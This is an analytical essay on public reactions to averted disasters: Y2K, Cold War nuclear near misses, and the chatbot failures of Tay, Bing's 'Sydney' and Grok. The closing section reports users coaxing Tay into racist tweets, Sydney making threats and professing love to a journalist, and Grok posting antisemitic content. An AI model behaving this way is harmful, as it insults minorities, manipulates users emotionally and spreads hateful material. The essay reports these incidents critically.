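Y2K arose because programmers had written years with two digits to save expensive storage, which left computers unable to tell 2000 from 1900. People first worried about old business software, but by the late 1990s they also feared that chips inside lifts, vehicles and factory equipment would fail. The most pessimistic forecasters predicted that failures in one system would bring down others until much of the economy stopped.

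The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on Y2K, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Worldwide estimates ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion, though there was no agreed way to count the cost. On the night of the date change, emergency managers in all 50 states were on duty and in contact with the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the first time they had done this for a single expected hazard.

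People reported hundreds of faults in the following weeks, almost all of them minor. Some Medicare payments arrived late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked less well than usual. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, mentions a video shop whose computer charged a late fee of $91,250 because it calculated that a tape had been out since 1900.

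Gallup found that the share of Americans expecting major Y2K problems fell from 34 percent in December 1998 to 7 percent a year later. At first, most people credited the repairs for the lack of trouble. In a CBS News poll just after the date change, 63 percent gave that explanation, and only 32 percent thought the problems had not been serious to begin with.

The sceptical view seems to have gained ground later. When YouGov polled 1,000 Americans in January 2024, 25 percent of those who said they had been concerned about Y2K thought it had been effectively managed, compared with 9 percent of the others. Both groups were much more likely to call it an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources. The size of the change is uncertain because the two surveys worded their questions differently and some of the people YouGov asked would have been children in 1999. But its direction matches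 the studies of failed terrorist attacks, in which people's sense of how close the danger had come faded with time.

### Was the danger exaggerated?

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had doubted the danger before 2000, accepts that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems but argues that most of the money was wasted. He thinks organisations should have repaired their few vital systems in advance and fixed the others if they failed.

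His best evidence comes from countries that did much less. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italian organisations repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe and many poorer countries almost ignored the problem. None of these places suffered serious disruption, and neither did the many unprepared small businesses and schools in richer countries.

The Senate committee offered several explanations. Countries that started late could use tools and lessons from those that had started early, and some did more work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Others temporarily set their computers' clocks back or put extra staff on standby to run things by hand. The committee also noted that the United States relied more on computers.

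Quiggin replies that this last point is absurd for a country like Italy, where computers were widely used. If the standard account of the fault was right, countries with older machines should also have had the worst failures. He also asks why Australia didn't wait if late starters could borrow the early starters' tools and get through cheaply. That is a good argument against Australia's programme but a weaker one against America's, because somebody had to develop the tools first.

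Some of the apparent calm abroad came from poor reporting. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the international Y2K centre, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman said that many people overseas were embarrassed about their problems. They could have hidden a faulty payroll system, but hardly a national power cut.

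Quiggin also argues that 1999 was a test, because many organisations began their 2000 financial year then. Consultants had predicted that 35 percent of all failures would happen in 1999, about half as many as in 2000. Nobody reported a failure in a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was none. But by the usual statistical standard, having no failures is consistent with an expected number as high as three, which doubles to six for 2000. The 1999 record makes mass failure very unlikely but doesn't rule out a handful of serious ones.

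The committee's own figures on embedded chips support the sceptics. Analysts had projected in late 1998 and early 1999 that 2 to 3 percent of the chips would fail, but tests late in 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower.

Both sides had a stake in their verdicts, since the Senate committee had spent almost two years pressing organisations to make repairs and Quiggin had predicted in print that the repairs were unnecessary. Quiggin's case for a much smaller programme seems stronger to me than the committee's case that all the spending was needed. But Italy repaired its critical systems, so its experience does not show what would have happened without any repairs. Peter de Jager, who had given some of the earliest warnings, told Time, "We had a problem. For the most part, we fixed it." That may well be true of the vital systems, even if much of the other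 work was unnecessary.

### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the Y2K danger was serious and that it was trivial. If it was trivial, a quiet January was certain. If it was serious, the repairs gave perhaps a 90 percent chance of a quiet January. Seeing one should therefore raise their estimate of the probability that the danger was trivial only from 50 to 53 percent, which is far from enough to be certain that Y2K was a hoax.

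Places that did not prepare provide better evidence. Suppose a serious fault would have left an unprepared country with only a 20 percent chance of a quiet January. If January was quiet there anyway, the probability that the danger was trivial should rise from 53 to 85 percent. But if the country had repaired its vital systems, and so had an 80 percent chance, the probability should rise only to 58 percent. The dispute over how much work Italy did therefore matters more than the quiet night in America.

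The paradox describes a mistake only if the danger was real. That is in dispute for Y2K, so the paradox cannot justify dismissing all criticism of the spending, though people sometimes use it that way. It can also protect wasteful programmes. Quiggin observes that a manager who recommended full repairs could always credit them if nothing went wrong, while one who recommended waiting would gain little if right and risked blame or a lawsuit if wrong.

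### Why the receptions differed

| Feature | Three Mile Island | Y2K |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | One damaged plant, in the news for days | Scattered repairs, then a quiet night |
| Dread | 12 percent of Americans extremely worried for themselves or their families | 3 percent expected major problems in their own lives |
| Trust | Majorities thought the company had concealed the danger | Officials had predicted minor problems, and minor problems occurred |
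| Novelty | An unfamiliar accident in a technology that stayed in use | An unfamiliar fault that largely expired on one date |

The Y2K failures that did happen were easy to miss. In surveys before the date change, over 70 percent of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, but the public knew about almost none of them. Few people dreaded the date. Gallup found in 1999 that half of Americans planned no precautions and only 6 percent planned to buy a generator or heater.

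Three Mile Island also seemed to prove that critics who had called nuclear plants unsafe were right and the industry was wrong. Y2K embarrassed the people who had given the direst warnings, because little went wrong when the year 2000 began. People who remembered predictions of social collapse but had never seen the repairs could easily conclude that the problem was invented.

Novelty probably had opposite effects in the two cases because an event's signal value depends on whether something worse could follow. Dozens of American reactors were still running after the 1979 accident, but there was little left to fear from the Y2K fault once 2000 had arrived.

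The hurricane experiments leave out much of this. Their participants knew that hurricanes were real and had only to decide how far to protect themselves. With an unfamiliar technology, people must also judge whether the hazard exists and whether the people managing it are competent. They may therefore conclude that there was never a disaster to avert, a third reading besides the resilient and vulnerable ones. People who conclude this credit nobody with preventing a disaster, so they could be less willing to pay for the next set of repairs, though none of these polls tested that.

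Some of the contrast matches the laboratory results. A melted core is visible damage, which tends to make people read a near miss as a sign of vulnerability, and Y2K left almost no visible damage. But the two cases differ in every row of the table, so they can't show which difference mattered most. Polls about whether to build power plants also measure something different from a household's decision to evacuate. The public can react only to events it hears about, and it didn't hear about many nuclear weapons accidents for decades.

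## What changed when nuclear near misses came out decades later?

Between 1961 and 1983 the American and Soviet armed forces had several nuclear close calls that only insiders knew about. Memoirs, a defector's account and declassified papers later made four of them famous. By then readers knew that no bomb had gone off, and some of the people who could have explained what happened were dead.

| Event | What stopped it | How the public learned |
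|---|---|---|
| Bomber crash at Goldsboro, January 1961 | One switch in a hydrogen bomb stayed on "safe" | News of the crash at the time; an engineer's secret memo in 2013 |
| Soviet submarine B-59, October 1962 | An officer calmed the captain | A Russian newspaper in 1995; a conference in Havana in 2002 |
| Petrov's false warning, September 1983 | The duty officer and his superiors judged the alarm false | A Soviet general's memoirs in 1993 |
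| NATO exercise Able Archer 83, November 1983 | Disputed | A book based on a defector's account in 1988; a US intelligence review in 2015 |

### The switch at Goldsboro

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina. Each bomb had a yield of about 4 megatons, roughly 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The crash made the news, but the Air Force said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion, according to *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina*.

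A bomb of this type armed itself in stages. A crew member first pulled out a pin using a cord that ran to the cockpit. After the bomb left the plane, pressure switches confirmed that it was falling, a parachute opened, a timer ran, batteries started up, and a crush switch sent the firing signal when the bomb hit the ground. At Goldsboro nobody pulled the pin, but the fuselage twisted as it broke apart and tore the pin out of one bomb, and the other stages followed. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes an engineer in an internal film made by Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bomb's safety devices: "When it hit the ground, it tried to fire." One switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit and had left on "safe", still prevented an explosion.

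The second bomb's parachute did not work, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. But the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that the shock of hitting the ground turned the bomb's switch to "armed" and broke the contacts inside. (The Archive is a private research group at George Washington University that obtains and publishes government documents.) The second bomb was not close to exploding, but it showed that a violent crash could turn the same kind of switch that had saved the first. The Sandia film also mentions some thirty other incidents in which such a switch had operated by accident. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from that count without knowing how many switches were in service and for how long.

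In 1969, Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote the memo that later made the case famous. He was checking a popular account of the crash and found errors in it, including an overstated yield. But he agreed with its main claim and wrote that a single low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and "a major catastrophe". The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo, and the Guardian published it in September 2013. The story was already in print before 1969, so the memo's publication gave the public confirmation from the government's own expert.

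The engineers in the film say the escape can be read two ways. Some people could conclude that "the bomb worked exactly like designed", while others could point out that all but one of the switches had operated. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, took the second view. He told a private meeting in January 1963 that only "the slightest margin of chance" had averted an explosion, and used the accident to argue against letting commanders fire nuclear weapons without the president's approval.

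Insiders did make some changes. Sandia's analysts pressed for the quick removal of the cords that had pulled the pins. But bombers kept flying around the clock with nuclear weapons on board for another seven years, until the Pentagon ended the practice after a crash in Greenland in January 1968 (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). That crash and an earlier one in Spain had contaminated land with plutonium and caused diplomatic disputes. The visible contamination may have led the Pentagon to end the flights when a secret near-detonation had not, though by 1968 the United States also had many more missiles and depended less on bombers.

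In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts warned that they could not predict how some weapons would behave in an accident. Because no accidental detonation had occurred, senior officials decided they could commission more studies and improve the weapons gradually. This decision showed outcome bias and disturbed the Sandia engineers. Secrecy can't explain the officials' calm, because they had the technical reports.

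### The captain of B-59

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet navy sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy did not know about these torpedoes. On 27 October 1962 American ships hunted one of the submarines, B-59, and signalled it to surface by dropping practice depth charges the size of hand grenades.

B-59 surfaced that night to recharge its batteries. Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was aboard, and he later described planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights, and more than 300 cannon shells fired near the vessel. According to the National Security Archive (2022), the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought a war had started, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway and delayed Savitsky.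 Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order for the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

This account comes mainly from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine. An older version, from B-59's radio intelligence officer Vadim Orlov, puts the captain's outburst earlier, while the submarine was under water and the depth charges were exploding. Orlov said that Savitsky ordered the crew to assemble the torpedo and shouted that they would sink the Americans and die themselves. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Two other crew members later supported Orlov, but none of these witnesses was on the conning tower with Savitsky and Arkhipov.

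The commanders left the incident out of the report they drafted in December 1962. The incident stayed secret until 1995, when the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi published Orlov's story in a Russian newspaper. Arkhipov responded at a conference in Moscow in 1997, where he confirmed the searchlights and the shooting but treated the newspaper story as part of a plot to discredit the Soviet armed forces. He never mentioned his own role. Savitsky had already died. The story became widely known in the West after a conference in Havana in October 2002.

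Orlov thought an accident was a greater danger than a deliberate launch, because exhausted men were handling weapons in extreme conditions. An episode on B-130 supports him. Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo tubes, including the nuclear one, to impress the Communist Party's political officer. He then told his subordinates that he did not intend to fire, because "we would go up with it if we did".

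### Petrov's screen

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the watch officer, decided the alarm was false. He said in later interviews that the system had reported only five missiles and that a real attack would have begun with many more. The public learned of the incident from the 1993 memoirs of Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces.

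In the popular version, Petrov saved the world by disobeying orders. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* credits him with breaching protocol and not informing his superiors. But the historian Simon Miles writes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Petrov dismissed the alarm at once and that the General Staff in Moscow immediately accepted his conclusion.

If Miles is right, the system had at least one more defence than the popular story suggests. He also argues that commanders who seriously expected a surprise attack would have challenged Petrov, since the warning would have confirmed their fears. His argument is reasonable, but the commanders may have distrusted a satellite system that was only a year old. The same people might have responded differently if the screen had shown more missiles or if a worse crisis had been under way.

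### A war game and a one-source story

Able Archer was a yearly exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise came at a bad time, after the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September and just before new American missiles were due to arrive in Europe. In the script, Soviet forces invaded West Germany and NATO eventually fired nuclear weapons.

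Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. His account appeared in a book in 1988. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board finished a secret review based on more than 75 interviews. The National Security Archive obtained it in October 2015 after a 12-year effort.

*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes the Board's conclusion that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The Board reported that Soviet units had moved nuclear weapons by helicopter to the forces that would fire them, and had grounded nearly all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November. Leonard Perroots, an American general in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert but chose not to raise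 his own forces' readiness. The Board called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". It also criticised a 1984 intelligence estimate that concluded Soviet leaders had seen no real danger of imminent conflict.

Miles thinks the 1984 estimate was right. He used East German and Czechoslovak archives and interviews with Soviet officials, which most earlier writers had not used. East German officers had described the exercise's script in advance and noted that it did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. Soviet listeners monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a genuine order. The Soviet leadership's next meeting, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the script moved to nuclear weapons, when a frightened government should have been most watchful. Miles traces nearly all the evidence for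 a war scare to Gordievsky. Later authors cited him and then cited one another.

Even the dates of Able Archer 83 are disputed. A British intelligence summary and one historian date the exercise to 2 to 11 November, but the National Security Archive's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) rejects those dates based on a US Air Force report.

Miles's evidence is strong on what Soviet leaders believed, although the KGB's own archives remain closed. It does less to rule out the danger that worried Perroots. In January 1989, shortly before he retired, he asked what might have happened if he had put American forces on alert in response to the Soviet alert. Each side could then have mistaken the other's precautions for preparations to attack, even if neither had been planning a war. Two senior CIA officials replied that his concerns were partly legitimate and that another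 officer in his position might have recommended an alert with "serious escalatory consequences", according to National Security Archive (2025). Able Archer probably did not bring the two sides to the verge of nuclear war, but it could have been an early step towards one.

### False alarms that made the news

Newspapers reported some other nuclear scares within days. On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a large Soviet attack appeared on the live screens of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip twice caused false missile warnings.

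Congress investigated while the machines were still in use. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in October 1980 that, in 18 months, 147 false warnings had been serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. In 1981 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published its own report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* The Air Force set up a separate site for software tests, so that test data could no longer reach the live screens.

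Hart and Goldwater nevertheless concluded that in one sense the whole system had worked, because people had judged the warnings correctly even though the machines had failed. Prompt disclosure let Congress order studies and accept repairs while the faults could still be fixed, but its investigators took the episode as evidence of resilience rather than a cause for alarm.

Some of the most frightening details also came out late. During one of these alarms, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Readers learned this only in 1996, from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director.

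It is hard to tell whether news of the alarms in 1979 and 1980 changed public opinion. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan about six weeks after the first alarm, and the invasion could have caused any rise in fear during the following year.

### How the press and officials reacted

Journalists mostly presented the late disclosures as alarming. The public radio station WWNO headlined its report on the Jones memo *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013). The Washington Post put the review of Able Archer on its front page, according to the National Security Archive's *New Edition of Able Archer 83 Sourcebook Launched* (2015). In *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), The World told listeners "just how close we came" to nuclear war. The Strategist's *America’s greatest intelligence failure?* called the review damning.

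Wellerstein followed the online discussion of the Goldsboro memo, a once-secret evaluation by the government's own specialist, and saw two common ways of dismissing it. Some people thought the bomb had no nuclear core because they had confused it with another lost bomb, dropped near Savannah in 1958. Others assumed that any fear of an accidental explosion was exaggerated, much like the people who decided after Y2K that there had never been a danger. Wellerstein was describing comments he happened to see, so they can't show how common these views were.

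Officials rarely agreed that they had come close to disaster. According to a Guardian report quoted in Kelly's *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone*, the American government had repeatedly denied that safety flaws in its weapons had endangered lives. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who had been deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff in 1983, called Gordievsky's revelations "self-serving falsifications". More recently, after the courts upheld a CIA decision to withhold the original of Perroots's warning, the US State Department removed 15 pages on Able Archer, including the warning, from a published volume of its official history. An official told the Washington Post in 2025 that the department did not have to give public notice.

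Officials kept near misses secret partly because they expected disclosure to frighten people. A 1959 Sandia study warned that an accidental nuclear explosion could cause "public and diplomatic reactions leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness". Nobody tested whether news of a near miss would have had the same effect.

Television programmes and books have continued to retell these stories. In the 2015 German television drama *Deutschland 83*, an East German spy prevents a Soviet strike during Able Archer. Three more books in 2018 presented the exercise as having nearly led to war. Two American television programmes marked the fiftieth anniversary of the submarine incident, and National Security Archive (2012) quotes a reviewer who found one of them "overheated".

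### What the surveys leave out

No pollster seems to have published results for the same question about nuclear danger from both before and after any of the four disclosures. Claims that the disclosures alarmed the public or left it indifferent therefore rest on press coverage and impressions.

The closest evidence is a survey of 1,133 Americans in February 2023. Smeltz, Kafura and Weiner, in *Majority in US Want to Learn More about Nuclear Policy*, report that 47 percent thought the country's nuclear weapons made it safer and 9 percent thought they made it less safe. Another 24 percent saw no difference, and 19 percent said they did not know enough to judge. Sixty-three percent thought the weapons had been effective at preventing conflict with other countries. When asked the main reason nobody had attacked the United States with nuclear weapons, 46 percent chose its ability to retaliate,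 the most common answer.

These answers could mean that the public has heard little about close calls, or that people have heard about them and were reassured. The survey results include no question about past accidents or false alarms. Only 30 percent of people said they were at least somewhat familiar with American nuclear policy. Of those, 56 percent thought the weapons made the country safer, compared with 43 percent of less familiar people. But people rated their own familiarity, and someone can know a good deal about deterrence without having heard of Goldsboro.

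Americans seem to know that a nuclear war would be terrible. *Examining the Contradictions Between the American Public's Perception of Nuclear War*, by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, quotes people surveyed in 1983 who expected nobody to survive. If people already imagine the worst possible outcome, a near miss can change only how likely they think it is. The 2023 survey suggests that most thought the chance was low even during the war in Ukraine. In that survey, 55 percent thought Russia was unlikely to use a nuclear weapon against the United States over U.S. support for Ukraine, and 28 percent thought it was likely.

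An ordinary before-and-after poll might also have missed an effect. If a fifth of adults heard about the Goldsboro memo and one in ten of those changed their mind about nuclear safety, national opinion would move by 2 percentage points. Two polls the size of the 2023 survey could reliably detect only changes of nearly 6 points or more. Even with 9,000 people in each poll, a 2-point change would barely reach statistical significance. An experiment that gave the memo to half of its participants would need far fewer people, because everyone in that half would have read it.

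### Control or luck

People who defend the record can point out that something worked in each case. A switch held at Goldsboro, Arkhipov talked to his captain, and Petrov's superiors believed him. They can add that deterrence, the threat of retaliation, has made leaders cautious, and Miles stresses that policymakers on both sides knew a nuclear war would be a disaster. Fear of dying can also restrain officers, as Shumkov's remark about his torpedo suggests.

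But deterrence and safety devices protect against different dangers. Deterrence gives a government a reason not to start a war, but it can't stop a falling bomb from arming itself, and it gives little protection against a captain who believes the war has already begun. The absence of a deliberate attack is therefore weak evidence that the weapons were safe from accidents.

Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, examined that second danger in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by comparing two theories about organisations that handle hazardous technology. According to high reliability theory, good training, backup systems and constant learning can make accidents extremely rare. According to the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory, complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly will sometimes fail in ways that nobody foresaw. Sagan used military records on close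 calls and concluded that they fitted normal accidents theory better.

One of his cases shows that adding a safeguard can create a new danger. In October 1962 a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the Air Force's sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases, but at one in Wisconsin somebody had wired it wrongly, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that a war had started, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

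*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report by the British research institute Chatham House, reviewed 13 cases of near nuclear use. It concluded that individual judgement had often prevented disaster, sometimes against the rules, and that the world had been lucky. Benoît Pelopidas, one of the researchers, has since argued that officials and scholars become overconfident when they credit good management with outcomes that nobody controlled. In his view, a crisis that ends well can leave people believing that they can manage the next one too.

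The absence of a nuclear explosion in those cases can't settle the argument. If each of the 13 had a 5 percent chance of ending in nuclear use, the world would have had about a 51 percent chance of escaping them all. At 1 percent the chance would be 88 percent. By the usual statistical standard, 13 escapes are consistent with a risk as high as one in five each time. (Most nuclear wars would leave survivors, so the observer selection argument described earlier changes these figures little.)

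The details of each case are more informative than the total. Luck clearly mattered at Goldsboro, because the crash defeated several safeguards at once and the last one had a record of operating by accident. It also mattered on B-59 if Ketov's story about the blocked stairway is true. On Miles's account, Petrov's alarm reached a second group of sceptics who would probably have stopped it anyway. Able Archer may have needed little luck to end safely unless someone on the American side had raised the alert. Sagan and Pelopidas seem to me right that luck contributed, but a list of 13 cases counts weak and strong cases equally, and some will look less dangerous as archives open.

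### Why the disclosures may have had little effect

None of the four disclosures seems to have led to an official inquiry like the one in 1980. It is unclear whether the public was equally unmoved, but there are three plausible reasons it might have been.

People may have felt that the danger had passed. By 2013 the Cold War had been over for two decades, the round-the-clock bomber flights had ended 45 years earlier, and Wellerstein says that today's weapons are much safer than the Goldsboro bombs. A reader who took the memo as news about old equipment was partly right. In 1980, by contrast, the faulty warning system was still running, just as dozens of reactors were still running after Three Mile Island. Safer bombs do not prevent false warnings or misunderstandings between armies, though, so the lessons of Petrov and Able Archer are less out of date than those of Goldsboro. If this explanation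 is correct, such stories should alarm people more when relations between nuclear powers are bad. The Archive published Arkhipov's account in English during the war in Ukraine, but nobody seems to have polled people about the submarine story then.

Knowing the ending may also have made the danger look smaller. Readers of the Jones memo knew that no bomb had exploded in North Carolina, and outcome bias would lead them to judge the risk by that outcome. But people who read about the 1979 and 1980 NORAD alarms also knew that no missiles had come, and Congress still investigated. In the hurricane experiments, participants knew that the earlier storm had spared everyone, yet a detail such as a near hit could cancel the reassurance. Knowing the ending can't explain the whole difference between 1980 and 2013. It may help explain why Three Mile Island frightened people more, since they followed that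 accident for days without knowing how it would end.

The third possibility is that the heroes in these stories reassured people. Readers can credit Petrov, Arkhipov or Perroots, and people tend to see an escape as a sign of resilience when it seems to result from skill. But the Goldsboro story has only a switch to credit, and the commenters Wellerstein saw were sceptical anyway, so people can dismiss the danger without a hero.

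A hero can also have the opposite effect. Space Daily's *The Soviet naval officer who refused to fire his nuclear torpedo* (2026) calls Arkhipov the reason most people alive today exist, which suggests that everyone's survival depended on one man being aboard. Miles thinks spies and heroic officials help explain why the Able Archer story has lasted. A hero may therefore draw more attention to a near miss without making people expect another. A researcher could separate these effects by giving some readers the popular version of Petrov's night and others the version in which Moscow agreed with him at once, then asking both groups how likely a false alarm is to start a war.

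The delay also made the stories easier to doubt. Savitsky could not answer Orlov, the Soviet navy's records of the submarine mission are still partly secret, and historians of Able Archer still disagree about what a defector remembered seeing. Torigian (2021), in *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*, opens his review of Miles's article with other famous Cold War anecdotes that are probably false, such as Khrushchev banging his shoe on a table at the United Nations. Investigators in 1980 could examine the NORAD computers and question the officers on duty, but anyone now asking how close B-59 came to firing has to rely on witnesses who were not on the conning tower or on Arkhipov, who was there but would not talk about the torpedo.

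## How did the public take chatbots that failed and were quickly withdrawn or fixed?

The nuclear disclosures came decades late, but people learned of the best-known chatbot failures within days or hours, often from screenshots of the chatbots' messages. In the three cases below, a chatbot produced hateful or threatening messages and its company soon stepped in. These were contained incidents rather than near misses, because no disaster was close. They could still have had signal value if people thought a more capable system might do something worse.

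| Chatbot | What went wrong | Time before the company acted | Company's explanation | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft, March 2016) | Racist and sexist tweets | 16 hours | An attack by users | Withdrawn for good, after a brief accidental return |
| Bing's chatbot, "Sydney" (Microsoft, February 2023) | Threats and declarations of love | 10 days from launch | Long conversations confused the model | Continued, with shorter conversations |
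| Grok (xAI, July 2025) | Antisemitic posts | 16 hours | Outdated code in an update | Continued, with a new version days later |

### Tay and its users

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It was supposed to chat like an American woman aged 18 to 24 and learn from the people who talked to it. Some users found they could make it repeat offensive statements, and it soon produced others, including praise for Hitler. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, report that Tay posted more than 93,000 tweets and that Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. A week later, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put it back online during a test, and it began posting about drugs.

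Microsoft blamed users from the start. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* described a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised the next day and also blamed a coordinated attack.

Much of the press accepted this explanation. *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) analysed 56 news stories from Spanish- and English-language outlets. Forty percent blamed Twitter users and 17 percent blamed Microsoft. Only 14 percent described the failure as a fault in Tay's learning code, and the coverage hardly mentioned the risks of the technology. A third of the stories referred to Tay as a human being or a "baby robot" that users had harmed, while 12 percent mentioned harm to the women and minorities Tay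 had insulted. About a fifth repeated remarks on the future of AI that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made at a company conference.

The sample is small, and its stated period, April to November 2016, leaves out the first week of coverage, when reporters knew less and may have been more alarmed. Stories that repeated Microsoft's explanation were not necessarily wrong, since people on internet message boards had shared instructions for making Tay repeat racist statements. But Microsoft had also released a program that would repeat them. Neff and Nagy quote a critic, Sinders, who called this a design flaw, given Twitter's well-known problems with harassment.

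Neff and Nagy read 1,000 tweets about Tay and found two themes. Some people saw Tay as a victim of bad users or a reflection of society. Others saw a threat and compared it with the murderous machines in the *Terminator* films. The second theme looks like a vulnerable reading, but several of the tweets quoted under it are plainly jokes. Neff and Nagy do not give the share of tweets in each group, so their study can't show which view was more common.

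Press coverage of Microsoft's chatbot Tay ranged from light to grave. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, treated it as an entertaining experiment that had gone wrong, while a journalist quoted by Wikipedia called it "artificial intelligence at its very worst". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* argues that headlines calling Tay a neo-Nazi gave it too much credit, because it had picked up associations between words without knowing what the Holocaust was.

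People who blamed the users treated Tay as a story about bad behaviour on the internet, which gave them little reason to revise their opinion of AI. Their reaction fits neither the resilient nor the vulnerable reading, because they were not saying that Microsoft's safeguards had worked or that the technology was dangerous. Their view was supported by a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which Neff and Nagy mention had 20 million registered users and no comparable scandal.

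### Sydney's ten days

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and opened it to a limited group of users in more than 169 countries. In long conversations it sometimes called itself Sydney, an internal codename, and its replies became hostile or emotional. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, published a long exchange in which it told him it loved him. According to GeekWire, he wrote that the conversation had unsettled him so deeply that he couldn't sleep afterwards. By the end of that week Microsoft had limited users to five exchanges per conversation. VentureBeat reported that the limit was meant to stop the chatbot "from getting real weird".

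Within days of the launch, and the night before Roose's column, Microsoft published a post that presented the chatbot's behaviour as partly a bug and partly entertainment. The post, *The new Bing & Edge*, reported that 71 percent of users had given the AI-powered answers a "thumbs up". It acknowledged that in conversations of 15 or more questions the model could become confused or copy the user's tone, but said that most people would not run into this. It also described the use of the chatbot for "social entertainment" as a promising discovery.

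Counting from Roose's column, Microsoft contained the problem in about a day. But Fortune (2023) reported that a user had shared disturbing replies from Sydney months earlier, though it could not confirm that they were authentic. Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature with that codename in India since late 2020. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote that he had first thought the earlier report was a hoax, and then asked whether the company had known in November how badly the chatbot could behave. To him, the earlier warning suggested that something was wrong with Microsoft's safeguards, even though the company acted quickly in February.

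Many users objected to the restrictions more than to the messages. PiunikaWeb (2023) collected posts with the hashtag #FreeSydney, including one complaining that Microsoft had "lobotomized" the chatbot. A Change.org petition, *#FreeSydney*, called the chatbot "a child like weirdo," asked Microsoft to preserve a copy for history, and gathered 1,661 signatures. These people saw the precaution itself as the harm, a reaction that is hard to find among the hurricane and nuclear cases. They were self-selected, since someone who found Sydney frightening had little reason to join a forum for Bing enthusiasts.

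Microsoft kept the chatbot. In April, the company said the chatbot ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and presented it as a normal part of Bing (Microsoft, 2023). This fit the view that Microsoft had found a bug and fixed it.

How far Microsoft had fixed Sydney depends on what the bug was. Shorter conversations made the behaviour rarer without removing its cause. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) traces the persona to an unusually long set of instructions, probably combined with imperfect training and a badly chosen method for selecting the model's words. Microsoft changed the product within weeks so that users could no longer call up the persona, but by then people had posted many of its messages online, and companies used that text to train later models. According to *AI Gossip* (2025), chatbots have since made unflattering remarks about Roose. Even so, a model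 that can imitate Sydney when asked is much less worrying than one that behaves like Sydney unprompted.

### Grok's outdated code

On 4 July 2025, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had significantly improved Grok, the chatbot on his social network X. According to Maginative, another update went live late on 7 July. The next day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The faulty code ran for 16 hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that xAI froze Grok's public account on the evening of 8 July, but users could still talk to it privately.

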